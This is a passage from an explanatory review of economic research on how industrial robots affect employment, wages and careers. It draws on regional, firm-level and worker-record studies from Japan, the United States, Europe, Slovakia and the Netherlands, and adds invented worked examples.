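Japan is the clearest example of robots and jobs increasing together. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) studied the period from 1978 to 2017 using data that let them calculate the price of each kind of robot. Prices fell more for some kinds than for others. Welding robots, for example, became cheaper relative to assembly robots, which gave car makers, who do a lot of welding, more reason to buy robots than makers of electrical machinery, who do a lot of assembly. The researchers compared industries that faced different price falls so they could separate the effect of cheaper robots from that of, say, a general boom in exports.

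Industries where robot prices fell more bought more robots and also employed more people. Adachi and colleagues attribute this to the productivity effect, meaning higher productivity and a larger scale of production. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, cites a figure from a 2020 draft: if lower prices lead an industry to use 1% more robots, its employment rises by 0.28%. A comparison of Japanese commuting zones also showed job gains, so the extra jobs in robot-using industries did not simply come at the expense of other industries nearby.

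According to a column on the study from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Japan was unusual because its factories adopted robots very early and Japanese firms made the robots. Building them created work in Japan, whereas most of that work is done abroad when a country imports its robots. ITIF also mentions Japan's labour shortage after the war.

The Japanese study may also measure a slightly different effect from the American one. When robots get cheaper, employers use them for new tasks, which displaces workers. Employers also save money on the tasks that robots already do, which displaces nobody. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, these savings always raise employment. Japan already had many robots, so lower robot prices may have largely made existing production cheaper rather than displaced more workers. If this is right, the two studies are compatible, because robots would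 reduce employment most when they first take over a task, while further improvements in the same robots could raise it.

### An early loss that reversed

The American losses may have been temporary. *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs* (Chung and Lee, 2023) analysed the same 722 commuting zones in five-year intervals, using later data, from 2005 to 2016. Exposure to robots reduced employment and wages in the earlier intervals and increased both in the more recent ones. The car industry accounted for most of this reversal. Chung and Lee argue that automation and digital technology had created new tasks there, which would be a reinstatement effect.

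ITIF puts the gain at 13 to 16 jobs for each robot installed, not for each additional robot per thousand workers. Stanford HAI's *Why Robots and AI May Not Herald a Job Apocalypse* (2020) summarises similar results from an earlier draft. In 2011–2016, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with an employment rate 0.78 percentage points higher, or 13 to 14 jobs per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures, in which one robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people, provide a check on the units. A rise of 0.78 points is 7.8 jobs per thousand people, and dividing by 0.6 gives 13 jobs per robot.

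For 2005–2010, the draft estimated a loss of about 45 factory jobs per robot and a 6.8% fall in wages for each robot per thousand workers. It is hard to believe that robots alone had effects this large. The wage effect is almost nine times Acemoglu and Restrepo's, and a welding robot does not do the work of 45 people. Car sales collapsed in the recession of 2008–2009 and later recovered, and the most exposed regions were those that made cars. The car industry's slump and recovery could therefore explain some of the loss and some of the later gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo ended their main analysis in 2007 to exclude the recession.

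Stanford HAI reports other explanations from Lee. A factory can expand only after its new robots have made it more productive, which takes time. Car makers had also begun to use robots for heavy lifting while people did detailed work next to them.

Results up to 2014 point to a partial recovery in employment. Over this longer period, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a smaller employment loss, 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.39, but a larger wage loss, about 1.1% instead of 0.77%. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that some jobs came back as wages in the affected zones continued to adjust. People who returned to work at these lower wages were still worse off, and the zones had not regained all the lost jobs.

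### Europe: first robots and later ones

European results vary as much as those from the United States and Japan. *Will robot replace workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024) summarises a study by Chiacchio and colleagues, which found that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate in European Union regions by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points, about half the local effect in the United States. Dauth and colleagues found no overall job loss in Germany, because growth in services made up for the jobs lost in manufacturing. Ciarli, Jaccoud and Petit (2022) examined 144 regions in seven countries and concluded that such contradictions reflect real differences in how regions and industries adjust.

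*Robots, ICT and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, covers industries in 20 EU countries from 1995 to 2020. It identifies two conditions that could explain some of the differences between regions and industries: whether an industry already had robots at the start, and how much it invested in information and communication technology (ICT), such as computers and software.

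Among industries that began without robots, employment grew faster in those that adopted them faster. For industries that already had some, the paper expresses the effect per standard deviation, a measure of how widely industries differ in the number of robots they add. Adding one standard deviation more robots was associated with annual employment growth 0.8 percentage points higher where investment in information and communications technology (ICT) was low, and 0.4 points lower where it was high. If these differences persisted for 25 years, an industry would end with about 22% more jobs than it otherwise would have in the first case and 10% fewer in the second. Hours worked followed a similar pattern, so employers mostly changed the number of people they employed rather than the length of the working week.

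In the task model, each additional task that robots take over displaces a larger share of the remaining workers, which may explain why the starting point matters. In the invented plant with ten equal tasks, the first task robots take over removes 10% of the work. If they already do three, the next removes about 14% of what is left, and if they already do eight, it removes half. High ICT investment could have a similar effect if software takes over the planning, stock-keeping and checking that people used to do around the robots, although the paper's data can't show which tasks disappeared.

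The BIS results are correlations. An industry that is growing quickly might both hire people and buy its first robots, and the study had no outside source of variation to rule this out. Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, analysed 18 industries in 32 European countries from 1994 to 2019 and also found that more robots went with fewer jobs in routine work. But the losses were smaller in industries with high exposure to AI, which seems to conflict with the BIS finding that outcomes were worse where digital investment was higher. The two measures are quite different, however, because ICT investment is money that firms spent, while Mammadov treats AI exposure as a fixed characteristic of an industry, based on the tasks it contains. An industry with a high score may simply employ many professionals whose work robots could not do.

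### Jobs lost in other countries

Robots can also displace workers in countries that did not install them. A company may have its goods assembled in Mexico because wages are lower there. If robots make assembly in the United States cheap enough, the company has less reason to assemble in Mexico, and workers there lose their jobs.

Guarascio and colleagues review several studies of how robots in one country affect employment in another. Artuc and colleagues found that more robots in the United States reduced employment in Mexico, particularly in areas traditionally more exposed to foreign investment. Kugler and colleagues found losses in the parts of Colombia most exposed to American automation. In Brazil, Stemmler found that manufacturing's share of employment fell where industries were more exposed to foreign robots, while the share in less exposed industries such as mining rose. The Brazilian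 result suggests that some people found other work. Guarascio and colleagues consider the evidence on total employment mixed.

Krenz and colleagues studied reshoring, the return of production to a company's home country. In 43 countries between 2000 and 2014, one more robot per thousand manufacturing workers was associated with a 3.5% increase in reshoring. The returning production does not necessarily bring back the same number of jobs, since robots may do much of the work, and the remaining jobs may require more skill.

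This complicates the estimates for single countries. A study of American commuting zones does not count assemblers in Mexico, so it understates how many people American robots displaced. The estimated job gains in Japan could have a similar problem. If Japanese industries that use robots grew partly by taking customers from foreign factories, a form of business stealing between countries, some of the new jobs in Japan replaced jobs elsewhere.

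### Coarse data, car towns and Chinese imports

All of the regional estimates depend on rough figures for where the robots are. Acemoglu and Restrepo used data on 19 industries, and *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) used only 14, most of them in manufacturing. A town where robots weld car bodies and a town where workers sew car seats by hand get the same exposure if the car industry employs the same share of people in each. About 30% of the robots in IFR's data had no industry listed, so Acemoglu and Restrepo divided them among industries in proportion to the rest. For the United States, IFR had no breakdown by industry before 2004.

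Exposed zones had more integrators, the firms that install and program robots, which suggests that the measure of exposure is broadly right. It is much less useful for physical work outside factories, because IFR's data put most services into a single category. The method therefore can't distinguish a region full of warehouses from one full of hotels.

A more serious problem is the car industry, whose share of local jobs explains 67% of the difference in exposure between US zones. The study therefore largely compares places that make cars with places that don't, and anything else that happened to car towns could distort the result. Acemoglu and Restrepo separated robots in car making from all others and found similar losses of 0.46 points for cars and 0.37 for the rest, both on the European measure. When they left out the most exposed 1% of zones, most of which are in Michigan, the estimated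 loss was larger. But the estimate for other industries has a margin of error of more than 0.2 points either way, so it is good evidence that robots outside car making also eliminate jobs, but weak evidence of how many. Chung and Lee's reversal depends even more on cars.

Accounting for Chinese imports and the share of routine jobs in each zone barely changed the estimated effect of robots. Chinese imports grew quickly in the same years and destroyed many factory jobs, about two and a half times as many as robots did by Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, but they mostly affected different industries. Textile makers faced strong Chinese competition and bought few robots, while car makers bought many. Adjusting for textiles, paper and printing, which were shrinking for other reasons, matters more. Without a separate adjustment for these industries, the estimated loss of jobs from robots is about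 30% smaller.

The age of the evidence is a harder problem. The main analyses in the two most influential studies end in 2007, and even the BIS data stop in 2020. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, reports that the number of robots per thousand US workers more than doubled between 2009 and 2017. Nearly all the robots in these studies were programmed machines in prepared surroundings, so an estimate of six jobs per robot is a poor guide to the effect of a machine that can find its own way around a building. Jobs should disappear and appear in similar ways, but the size of each effect could be very different.

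The effects of robots with learned perception may be harder to study by comparing regions. Car making is concentrated in a few places, so researchers could compare Detroit with regions that had hardly any robots. Drivers, cleaners and warehouse workers live almost everywhere. If robots take over their tasks across the country at about the same time, few unaffected regions will be left for comparison, and even a large national loss of jobs could be hard to detect.

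## Comparisons of firms that buy robots with firms that do not

Two factories in the same town and industry have the same exposure in the regional estimates, even if one has fifty robots and the other has none. To tell them apart, economists identify the firms that bought robots, called adopters, and compare them over several years with similar firms that have no robots. Most of these studies find that adopters end up with more workers than the comparison firms. Much of the apparent conflict with the regional studies that found job losses disappears once the adopters' competitors are included.

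### Finding the buyers

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) identified French robot purchases from customs records, a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, and the tax files of firms that had claimed a tax break for robots. Among 55,390 manufacturers, they found 598 that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. They probably missed some, because customs data on trade within the European Union cover only firms that import at least €460,000 of equipment and materials a year, about the price of four or five robots (*Online Appendix for "Competing with Robots"*). A small firm that bought two German robots could therefore be counted as a non-buyer unless it appeared in one of the other sources.

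Canada's border records are more complete because the country makes hardly any robots. *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) uses them to study firms that adopt robots, and *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020) describes the same research in detail. But an importer may be a dealer or an installer rather than a user. According to Statistics Canada, just over half of the 3,085 Canadian businesses that imported robots seem to use them in production.

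Once researchers have a list of adopters, they compare changes over time at those firms with changes at other firms. If an adopter grows from 100 to 115 workers while a similar firm without robots grows from 100 to 105, they attribute the extra ten workers to the robots. This is correct only if the adopter would have grown to 105 without robots.

### Firms that were growing anyway

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) used an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers that has included questions about robots every four years since 1990. Firms that adopted robots between 1990 and 1998 had over 50% more jobs in 2016 than in 1998, while firms that never adopted them had over 20% fewer. However, robots may not explain the whole difference, because adopters already produced more, produced more per worker and were more likely to export before they bought robots. Large manufacturers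 were also much more likely to buy robots in France, where 12 of the 21 with more than 5,000 workers did so, compared with 37 of the 34,280 with ten workers or fewer.

As with regions, a simple comparison of firms could make robots seem responsible for growth that had another cause, such as a large export contract. Acemoglu et al. (2025) also caution, in a paper on the Netherlands, that firms that adopt robots are often on a different trend from other firms.

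Koch and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating each firm's probability p of adopting robots from its sales, recent growth, productivity, exports and other characteristics. They gave each adopter a weight of 1/p and each non-adopter a weight of 1/(1 − p). An adopter with a 20% chance of buying robots counts five times, and so does a non-adopter with an 80% chance. This makes the two groups more alike, at least in the characteristics that the survey records.

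Koch and colleagues also checked whether firms were already producing more four years before they reported having robots, which would suggest that growth led to the robots rather than the reverse. Without the weights, output was already about 7% higher, and the difference was statistically significant. With the weights, the estimate was still about 7% but was less precise and no longer significant. Koch and colleagues take the loss of significance as reassuring, but some of the growth they attribute to robots may have started earlier.

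In the Canadian data, average employment at firms that adopted robots was flat for five years before the first robot, rose by about 10% in the year it arrived, and was still at the higher level five years later. A steady upward trend is therefore an unlikely explanation for the increase, although a big order that arrived in the same year as the robots would produce the same pattern.

### France: growth at adopters, losses at rivals

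Between 2010 and 2015, hours worked at French firms that adopted robots rose by 10.9% relative to firms of similar size and productivity in the same industry and area. If each firm counts in proportion to its workforce, the increase is 5.4%, so hours grew less at large adopters. Value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases, rose by 20%, while workers' share of it fell by 4.3 percentage points.

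It is unclear whether firms that adopted robots employed more manual workers. The share of production workers, defined here as people in unskilled industrial jobs, fell by 1.6 percentage points. Their number rose by 4.6% in one estimate and fell by 8.4% in another that gave larger firms more weight, but neither is precise enough to rule out no change.

Acemoglu and colleagues then looked at the adopters' competitors. Firms in the same main industry can face different amounts of competition from robot users, because they often sell some products in other industries. Of two plastics makers, for example, one may also sell metal parts in a market where robot users have a large share. Where robot users' share of a firm's markets was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's employment fell by 2.5%. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 0.4% to 4.6%.

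By 2015, adopters accounted for about 20% of manufacturing employment. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a 20-percentage-point rise in robot adoption added 0.7% to industry employment through the adopters' own growth and reduced it by 3.9% through competition, a net fall of 3.2%. Other versions of the calculation give losses of 1.2% to 4.1%. Comparing whole industries directly gives losses of 1.4% to 2.9%, none statistically significant at the 5% level. All the estimates are losses, so a loss is more likely than a gain, but its size is quite uncertain.

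These are also correlations, since the study had no outside source of variation in who bought robots. In the World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?*, Acemoglu considers the French results comparable to the job losses in the United States once competitors are included, even though the French firms that adopted robots grew.

### Two invented firms

Suppose an industry consists of two firms with 100 workers each. One buys robots and the other doesn't.

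| Invented industry | Workers before | Workers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 100 | 111 | +11% |
| Rival without robots | 100 | 82 | −18% |
| Whole industry | 200 | 193 | −3.5% |

A researcher who studied only the adopter would conclude that robots raise employment by 11%. Comparing the adopter with its rival would make the error worse, because the gap of 29 percentage points includes the jobs the rival lost because of the adopter's robots. Both figures are correct for the adopter, but the industry as a whole lost seven jobs.

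Suppose each worker originally made one unit of output and the robots cut the labour needed per unit by 20%. The adopter now needs 80 workers to make its original 100 units and another 14.4 to make the 18 units that the rival has lost. Its remaining 16.6 workers make about 21 units for new customers. The industry sells roughly 10% more than before, but this isn't enough to make up for the labour that the robots save, so seven jobs are lost.

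Business stealing by itself only moves work from one firm to another. If the adopter had needed as many workers per unit as its rival, the 18 jobs lost at the rival would have reappeared at the adopter. If the adopter had found more new customers, the industry could have gained jobs even though the rival still lost 18.

### A more favourable reading of French data

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, studied French manufacturing over a longer period, 1995 to 2017. They agree that firms employ more people after investing in modern equipment and that their competitors employ fewer. But they find that employment also rises across the industry, including among unskilled industrial workers.

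One study used an instrumental variable for French firms that import their machines. These firms tend to have established suppliers, some of which improve faster than others. If a supplier gains market share in Switzerland and in EU countries other than France, its machines have probably become better or cheaper, and its French customers benefit whether or not they were about to grow. Among the importers, a 10% increase in automation raised employment by about 3.7%.

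For whole industries, the same 10% led to 9.3% more employment, or 5.9% excluding firms that opened or closed. The higher industry figures are odd, because rivals' losses should make the effect smaller for an industry than for a single firm. Aghion and colleagues point to foreign competition as an explanation, since they find gains only in industries that face a lot of import competition and no significant effect in the others. In the invented example, if the rival were abroad, French statistics would include the 11 new jobs but none of the 18 lost ones.

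The two French studies also measure different things. Aghion and colleagues include numerically controlled machine tools and conveyor systems as well as robots. A better machine tool may help a machinist make more parts without taking over any of the machinist's tasks, so it raises productivity with little displacement. Aghion and colleagues' method is better at separating cause from coincidence, but Acemoglu and colleagues' results are more directly about robots. A country could gain jobs from modern equipment in general and still lose some to robots, particularly in industries where most competitors are domestic.

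### Spain and Canada: which jobs grow and which shrink

After correcting for which firms adopt robots, Koch and colleagues estimate that adoption raised a firm's output by almost 25% and its employment by about 10% within four years. The true interval could be as long as seven years, because the survey asks about robots only every four years. Low-skilled workers shared in the gains, average wages did not change significantly, and adopters were no more likely than other firms to report large workforce cuts.

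Firms without robots did worse, losing about 10% of their jobs as robot users' share of industry sales rose from zero to half. This estimate depends on how Koch and colleagues measured the spread of robots. When they instead used the International Federation of Robotics' count of robots in each industry, the estimated effect on firms without robots was close to zero and not statistically significant.

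In Canada, the gain in total employment was smaller. Dixon found that 1% more investment in robots was associated with about 0.015% more employees. Doubling a firm's stock of robots was therefore associated with about 1% more employees, but also with about 5% fewer managers. Dixon attributes the drop in managers to robots doing a task the same way every time, which reduces the time managers spend checking for mistakes. Firms that invested in robots also said that improving quality had become more important to them, but reported no similar change for cutting labour costs.

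Among workers who were not managers, doubling a firm's stock of robots was associated with 2% to 6% fewer middle-skilled workers, meaning those with vocational or trade qualifications. The number of low-skilled workers rose by 1% to 4%, and the number of graduates by about 1%. Dixon suggests that robots took over precise, complicated work such as machining, while people without qualifications did simple tasks that were still hard to automate. The skill data come from surveys between 2001 and 2006, and perception systems trained with machine learning may since have made many of those tasks easier to automate.

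A firm that grows after adopting robots does not necessarily add manual jobs. Koch and colleagues cite research by Humlum, who found that adopters in Denmark replaced production workers with engineers, researchers and technicians. According to Guarascio and colleagues, Balsmeier and Woerter found that Swiss firms investing in digital automation employed more high-skilled and fewer low-skilled people, with a small net gain in jobs.

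### Labour shortages and American factories

A firm may also buy robots because it can't find enough people. Benmelech and Zator (2023), in *Robots and Firm Investment*, found in German data that firms invested in robots when they had difficulty hiring, and employed more people afterwards. A robot that fills a vacant post doesn't displace anyone in that firm. It may also protect other jobs there if the firm would otherwise have had to turn down orders.

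This also complicates the comparison with other firms, because a firm with many vacancies has more work than it can handle and would probably have grown as soon as it found workers, with or without robots. Even so, Benmelech and Zator found a modest negative effect on total employment in the industries and regions most exposed to robots. They calculate that robots make up less than 0.3% of all spending on equipment, which may partly explain why the effect is modest.

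The working paper *Robots and Work* (December 2024) covers American manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022. Employment rose by about 15% at plants that adopted robots, compared with plants in the same industry and local labour market that did not. Job postings rose by about 150%, but a plant may post many jobs to replace people who leave. Plants without robots lost workers, and the gains and losses almost cancelled out across the industry. An earlier version, *The Effects of Robots on the Workplace* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2024), concluded that jobs were lost only at plants that lost out to competitors using robots.

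The American and French results for adopters are similar, but one study finds almost no change in industry employment and the other finds a fall of 3.2%. A small difference in how much rivals lose is enough to explain this gap. In the invented industry, total employment would have stayed the same if the rival had lost 11 workers instead of 18. Rivals' losses are the least certain part of these studies, so the estimates for whole industries are less reliable than those for adopters.

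### From firms to the whole economy

Firm studies give good evidence that manufacturers seldom shrink after buying robots. The finding holds in several countries and with different ways of identifying adopters, but *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups* lists several studies in which automation was associated with lower employment. There is also reasonable evidence that competitors lose jobs, so robots may displace workers at factories that never had any.

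This method can't measure the effect of robots on a whole economy. Like a comparison of regions, it can't detect benefits that reach everyone. A comparison of manufacturers also misses any jobs created in services. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their 3.2% leaves out such effects. Koch and colleagues had to assume that industries do not affect each other, although industries buy each other's products and compete for the same workers.

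Net changes in a firm's employment also do not show turnover. At Canadian firms that adopted robots, both hiring and departures of non-managers increased. A firm can therefore grow while many of its existing workers leave, and company totals do not show what happens to them next.

Comparisons limited to surviving firms also miss the jobs lost when firms close. The French sample contains only firms that were active throughout 2010–2015, so if competition from a robot user drove a rival out of business, the rival's lost jobs aren't counted. Koch and colleagues found weak evidence that Spanish firms without robots were more likely to close as robots spread through their industry. New firms can add jobs, however, and Aghion and colleagues found a larger industry gain when they included openings and closures.

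## Records of individual workers: who loses and who gains

A factory that grows after buying robots may have kept its workers or replaced many of them. To find out which, economists use linked employer-employee records, usually from tax or social security offices, which list who worked for whom, for how long and at what pay. They can then follow people for years and see who stays, changes employers, earns less or stops working.

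Records that follow the same workers also avoid a distortion in average wages, which rise when a plant loses its lowest-paid workers even if nobody gets a raise. But the records can't show jobs that a factory would have offered if it had not bought a robot.

### Germany: more people stay, fewer come in

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used German social security records from 1994 to 2014, which cover private-sector employees but not the self-employed or civil servants. They first compared 402 counties, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had compared American regions. Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs. An early version, *German Robots*, estimated the loss at two. Other sectors gained about two jobs per robot, so total employment hardly changed.

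Almost 90% of those gains were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security firms that work for other companies. Some of these may be old factory jobs with a new employer, since when a plant outsources its cleaning, its cleaners move from manufacturing to services in the statistics. The offset also came almost entirely from robots in car making. Robots in other industries were associated with a similar loss in manufacturing but hardly any gain in services. All of these estimates are uncertain. The effect on manufacturing ranges from a loss of 3.8 jobs per robot to a gain of 0.4, using the more cautious of the study's two margins of error.

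Dauth and colleagues then traced where the people working in manufacturing in 2014 had been 20 years earlier. The table shows the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers, for every 10,000 manufacturing jobs a county had in 1994.

| People in manufacturing in 2014 | Change |
|---|---|
| Still at their 1994 plant | +17 |
| In manufacturing in 1994, now at another plant | −25 |
| Entered the labour market after 1994 | −25 |
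| In another sector in the same county in 1994 | −5 |
| In another region in 1994 | 0 |
| Without a job in 1994 | −9 |
| Total | −47 |

Workers already in manufacturing when the robots came account for only 8 of the 47 missing jobs. They were more likely to stay at their plant but less likely to find work at another plant. The other 39 jobs would have gone to people entering manufacturing, most of them young. Young people in these counties more often started work in services.

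Three-quarters of the additional people who stayed at their plant had changed occupation by 2014. Their new occupations tended to pay more and involve less routine work. There was no sign that they had gone back to university, so they apparently learned the new work at the plant or in short courses.

The researchers also followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers for 20 years. They compared industries that added many robots (26 per 1,000 workers) with industries that added few (5.5). Workers in the industries that added many robots spent 171 more days with their original employer. Their total earnings over the 20 years were lower by 8.7% of one year's pay, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

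Machine operators did much worse, losing about 41% of a year's pay, or roughly 2% a year for 20 years. Workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Managers, engineers and scientists may have gained a little.

Dauth and colleagues conclude that robots mainly widened the gap between workers who stayed at their plant and similar workers who had to leave. Their figures only partly support this. Someone who stays longer at one plant has less time to earn money at others, so lower earnings elsewhere don't prove that moving was costly. The sample also includes only people aged 22 to 44 in 1994 who had been in their job for at least two years, so it leaves out most workers who were close to retirement when the robots arrived.

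### How an occupation can close without dismissals

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers spread evenly across 40-year careers, so that 25 retire each year. Employers stop hiring beginners but dismiss nobody. After ten years 750 workers are left, and after twenty years 500. A study that followed the original 1,000 would find no dismissals and perhaps rising pay, because the remaining workers are experienced and increasingly scarce. Yet the occupation closed to beginners in the first year, and that closure is one of the three conditions for irrevocable change.

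In German manufacturing, the share of workers under 30 who had completed an apprenticeship fell by about 0.09 percentage points for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, while the share with a degree rose by about 0.11 points. For a county with ten more robots per 1,000 workers, that is a fall of about one point in the apprenticeship share and a rise of about one point in the degree share. Apprenticeship is the usual route into German factory work, and about three-quarters of the workers in the 20-year sample had completed one.

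The evidence is indirect, however. The figures for entrants cover manufacturing as a whole, so they can't show whether employers stopped hiring beginners in one trade, such as welding, but kept hiring them in others. If many occupations had closed to beginners, the average age of manufacturing workers should also have risen noticeably, but the estimated rise was small and very imprecise.

The young people did not necessarily lose either. A degree and an office job may suit a 19-year-old better than the factory job that never came up. But someone who would have done well with machines and badly at university has lost an option, and that loss won't appear in records of dismissals or pay cuts.

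### Slovakia: effects close to zero

Slovakia makes more cars per head than any other country. It had almost no robots in 2004 and about 4.5 per 1,000 workers by 2022. Bělín therefore treats it as a demanding test of the idea that robots displace workers. He used records of nearly all employment contracts in the country to measure how each person's pay in the same job changed as robots spread through the industry. He used robot adoption in eight countries outside Europe, including China, Japan and the United States, as an instrumental variable.

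The table shows how much of each end-of-period outcome Bělín attributes to the growth in robots. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Slovakia | 2004–2010 | 2011–2019 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | +0.2% | +0.8%* | +0.1% |
| Moves to another employer | −0.8%* | −0.1% | +0.6%* |
| Dismissals | +0.9%* | −0.3% | +0.2% |

Even the statistically significant effects are tiny. Slovakia had about 292,000 dismissals in 2010, and 0.9% of them is about 2,600. The estimates for 2011–2019 are precise enough to rule out mass displacement among people who already had jobs, with a plausible range from 0.7% fewer dismissals to 0.1% more. The records don't give reasons for jobs ending, so Bělín inferred dismissals from gaps in people's employment, and some of them were probably retirements.

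Growth may have helped workers in the Slovak car industry, where the number of contracts doubled from 47,000 in 2004 to 94,000 in 2019. An employer that is doubling its workforce has little reason to dismiss anyone. Robots could have a different effect in an industry whose sales are flat.

Bělín's evidence on hiring is weaker. Using a survey from 2017 to 2022, he found no consistent fall in employment in the occupations whose tasks robots perform, but these estimates are much less precise, particularly for craft workers and machine operators. In Germany most of the adjustment came through hiring, so the Slovak results are most precise for the outcomes on which the German effects were also small.

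### The Netherlands: lower pay or fewer days at work

Two groups of researchers have studied Dutch records and reached different results. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, identified 218 industrial firms that imported robots between 2009 and 2020. They separated workers whose tasks robots could take over, such as those in routine manual jobs, from everyone else. After a firm adopted robots, hourly pay fell by about 5% for workers in routine manual jobs and rose by about 3% for the others.

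Much of this reflects who works at these firms. Even before buying robots, they employed people with unusually high earning power in jobs that robots don't do. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared the same person before and after adoption, the gain shrank to 1.5%. The loss shrank to 0.8%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between the two groups within the same firm, which widened by about 2.3%, holds up better.

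Firms without robots showed a similar split. As their competitors adopted robots, these firms paid more to workers whose tasks robots could not do, probably because those competitors were trying to hire the same people. Workers in routine manual jobs fell further behind their colleagues.

In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) measured spending on all kinds of automation in every private industry except finance. Firms tend to automate in occasional bursts, so the researchers could compare workers' careers before and after a burst. Workers already at the firm became more likely to leave. Over five years they lost an average of 9% of one year's earnings, according to a summary by the Public Policy Institute (2025), because they worked fewer days.

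An average loss of 9% of a year's pay can hide severe individual losses. If one worker in ten bore all of it, that worker would have lost 90%. An earlier version of the study, *Automatic Reaction* (2023), found that wage rates changed little and that state benefits replaced only part of the lost income. It also found that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and more gradually. Firms' spending on computers caused no such losses.

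One Dutch study finds a change in relative pay and little loss of work, while the other finds lost work and little change in pay. They looked at different firms. Robot importers are mostly large, and Bessen and colleagues found the biggest losses at small firms. Acemoglu and colleagues also kept people in their employment figures for only one year after they became unemployed and left out anyone who had retired, so their method would miss older workers who left a plant and never worked again.

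Similar groups of workers lost out in Denmark and China. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Humlum's study as finding negative effects on production workers in Denmark. Giuntella and Wang, whom Bělín cites, found that robot use in China was associated with lower employment, particularly among low-skilled workers. The Chinese result is closer to the American one than to the Slovak or German one, even though Chinese factories were also expanding. Growth in output alone evidently does not guarantee that workers keep their jobs.

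### Fewer steps up the ladder

People can also lose career prospects while keeping their job and pay. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, an article for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They used more than 18 million American résumés posted on job boards between 2000 and 2017 to calculate how often people moved from one occupation to another. They combined these rates with local wages to estimate each occupation's "career value", the lifetime earnings a worker in it can expect, with later years counting for less.

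A job's expected future pay can differ from its current pay. Suppose one job pays $40,000 and offers a 20% chance of moving to a $60,000 job next year, while another pays $42,000 and offers no chance of promotion. The first pays less today, but its expected pay next year is $44,000. If the chance of promotion falls to 5%, expected pay drops to $41,000, even though current wages haven't changed.

One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered local career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages, and the rest, about $1,100, came from fewer moves into better-paid occupations. In 2004, production workers often moved up into management or engineering. By 2016, fewer did, and more left for jobs that paid the same or less.

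Robots are only one cause of this wider decline. Between 2000 and 2016, rising wages added about $16,100 to the average career value, while poorer career paths reduced it by $12,500.

Petrova and colleagues used much the same method as Acemoglu and Restrepo's regional study, so their results share its weaknesses, including the heavy influence of car making. Résumés from job boards probably also underrepresent manual workers who find jobs through friends or notices posted at the workplace. The loss of career value is plausible, but the way it divides between wages and career paths may not hold exactly for factory-floor workers.

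### Education, age, sex and place

A degree protects workers less than one might expect. Petrova and colleagues found similar losses of career value at every level of education. In Germany, occupation predicted losses much better than schooling. In the Netherlands, workers with the least education did worst at firms that imported robots. Bessen and colleagues, however, found the largest losses among the middle-educated. Their measure includes automation outside factories, which may affect workers such as office clerks more than labourers.

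The age groups that lose most also differ by country:

- In Germany, young people lost openings in manufacturing, while incumbents mostly kept their jobs.
- In the Netherlands, both studies found larger losses among older workers. Acemoglu and colleagues drew the line at 55.
- In the United States, people with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most career value.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because each study measured something different. A beginner can choose other work before committing to a trade. A 58-year-old who loses a job has few working years left to find another and recover the lost pay. A mid-career worker usually keeps the job but has spent a decade preparing for a promotion that is now less likely.

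At Dutch firms that used robots, women fared worse than men, although more than 80% of the workers in the sample were men. In the United States, men lost more career value because their chances of advancement fell more sharply. Women were more likely to be demoted from management in areas with many robots, but they also responded by getting more education. Bělín found no consistent difference between the sexes in Slovakia. Men probably bear most of the total loss because they hold most of the jobs that industrial robots take over, even where women lose more individually.

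Where workers live matters because the new jobs have to be within reach. The most robot-intensive German counties include Wolfsburg and Ingolstadt, the homes of Volkswagen and Audi. A thriving car plant there can support many local service firms. A town that makes plastic parts with robots may have the same losses in its factories without the growth in services. In the United States, the losses of career value were concentrated in areas with a lot of manufacturing.

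### Wages, profits and the American wage gap

Part of the gain from robots goes to the firms' owners rather than to either group of workers. At Dutch firms that adopted robots, value added rose by about 15%, while the share of it paid to workers fell by 4.6 percentage points, close to the French figure. If workers at such a firm originally received 60 of every 100 euros of value added, they would afterwards receive about 64 of 115. Their total pay would rise by 6%, while the amount left for the owners would rise by 28%, from 40 to about 51 euros. Not all of that is profit, since the owners also have to pay for the robots.

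In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to automation. The losers were groups of workers who had specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. If most men without a high-school diploma worked in such jobs, for example, their pay fell behind that of groups who did other work.

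This figure covers specialised software and other machinery as well as robots, so it doesn't show the effect of robots alone. It also depends on how well the researchers could separate automation from other pressures on the same workers. Factory workers without degrees faced Chinese imports, weaker unions and employers with growing market power, all of which could have held down their pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for several of these and concluded that market power and the decline of unions played no major role. But their measure of automation relies partly on falls in labour's share of an industry's income, which can have several causes at once.

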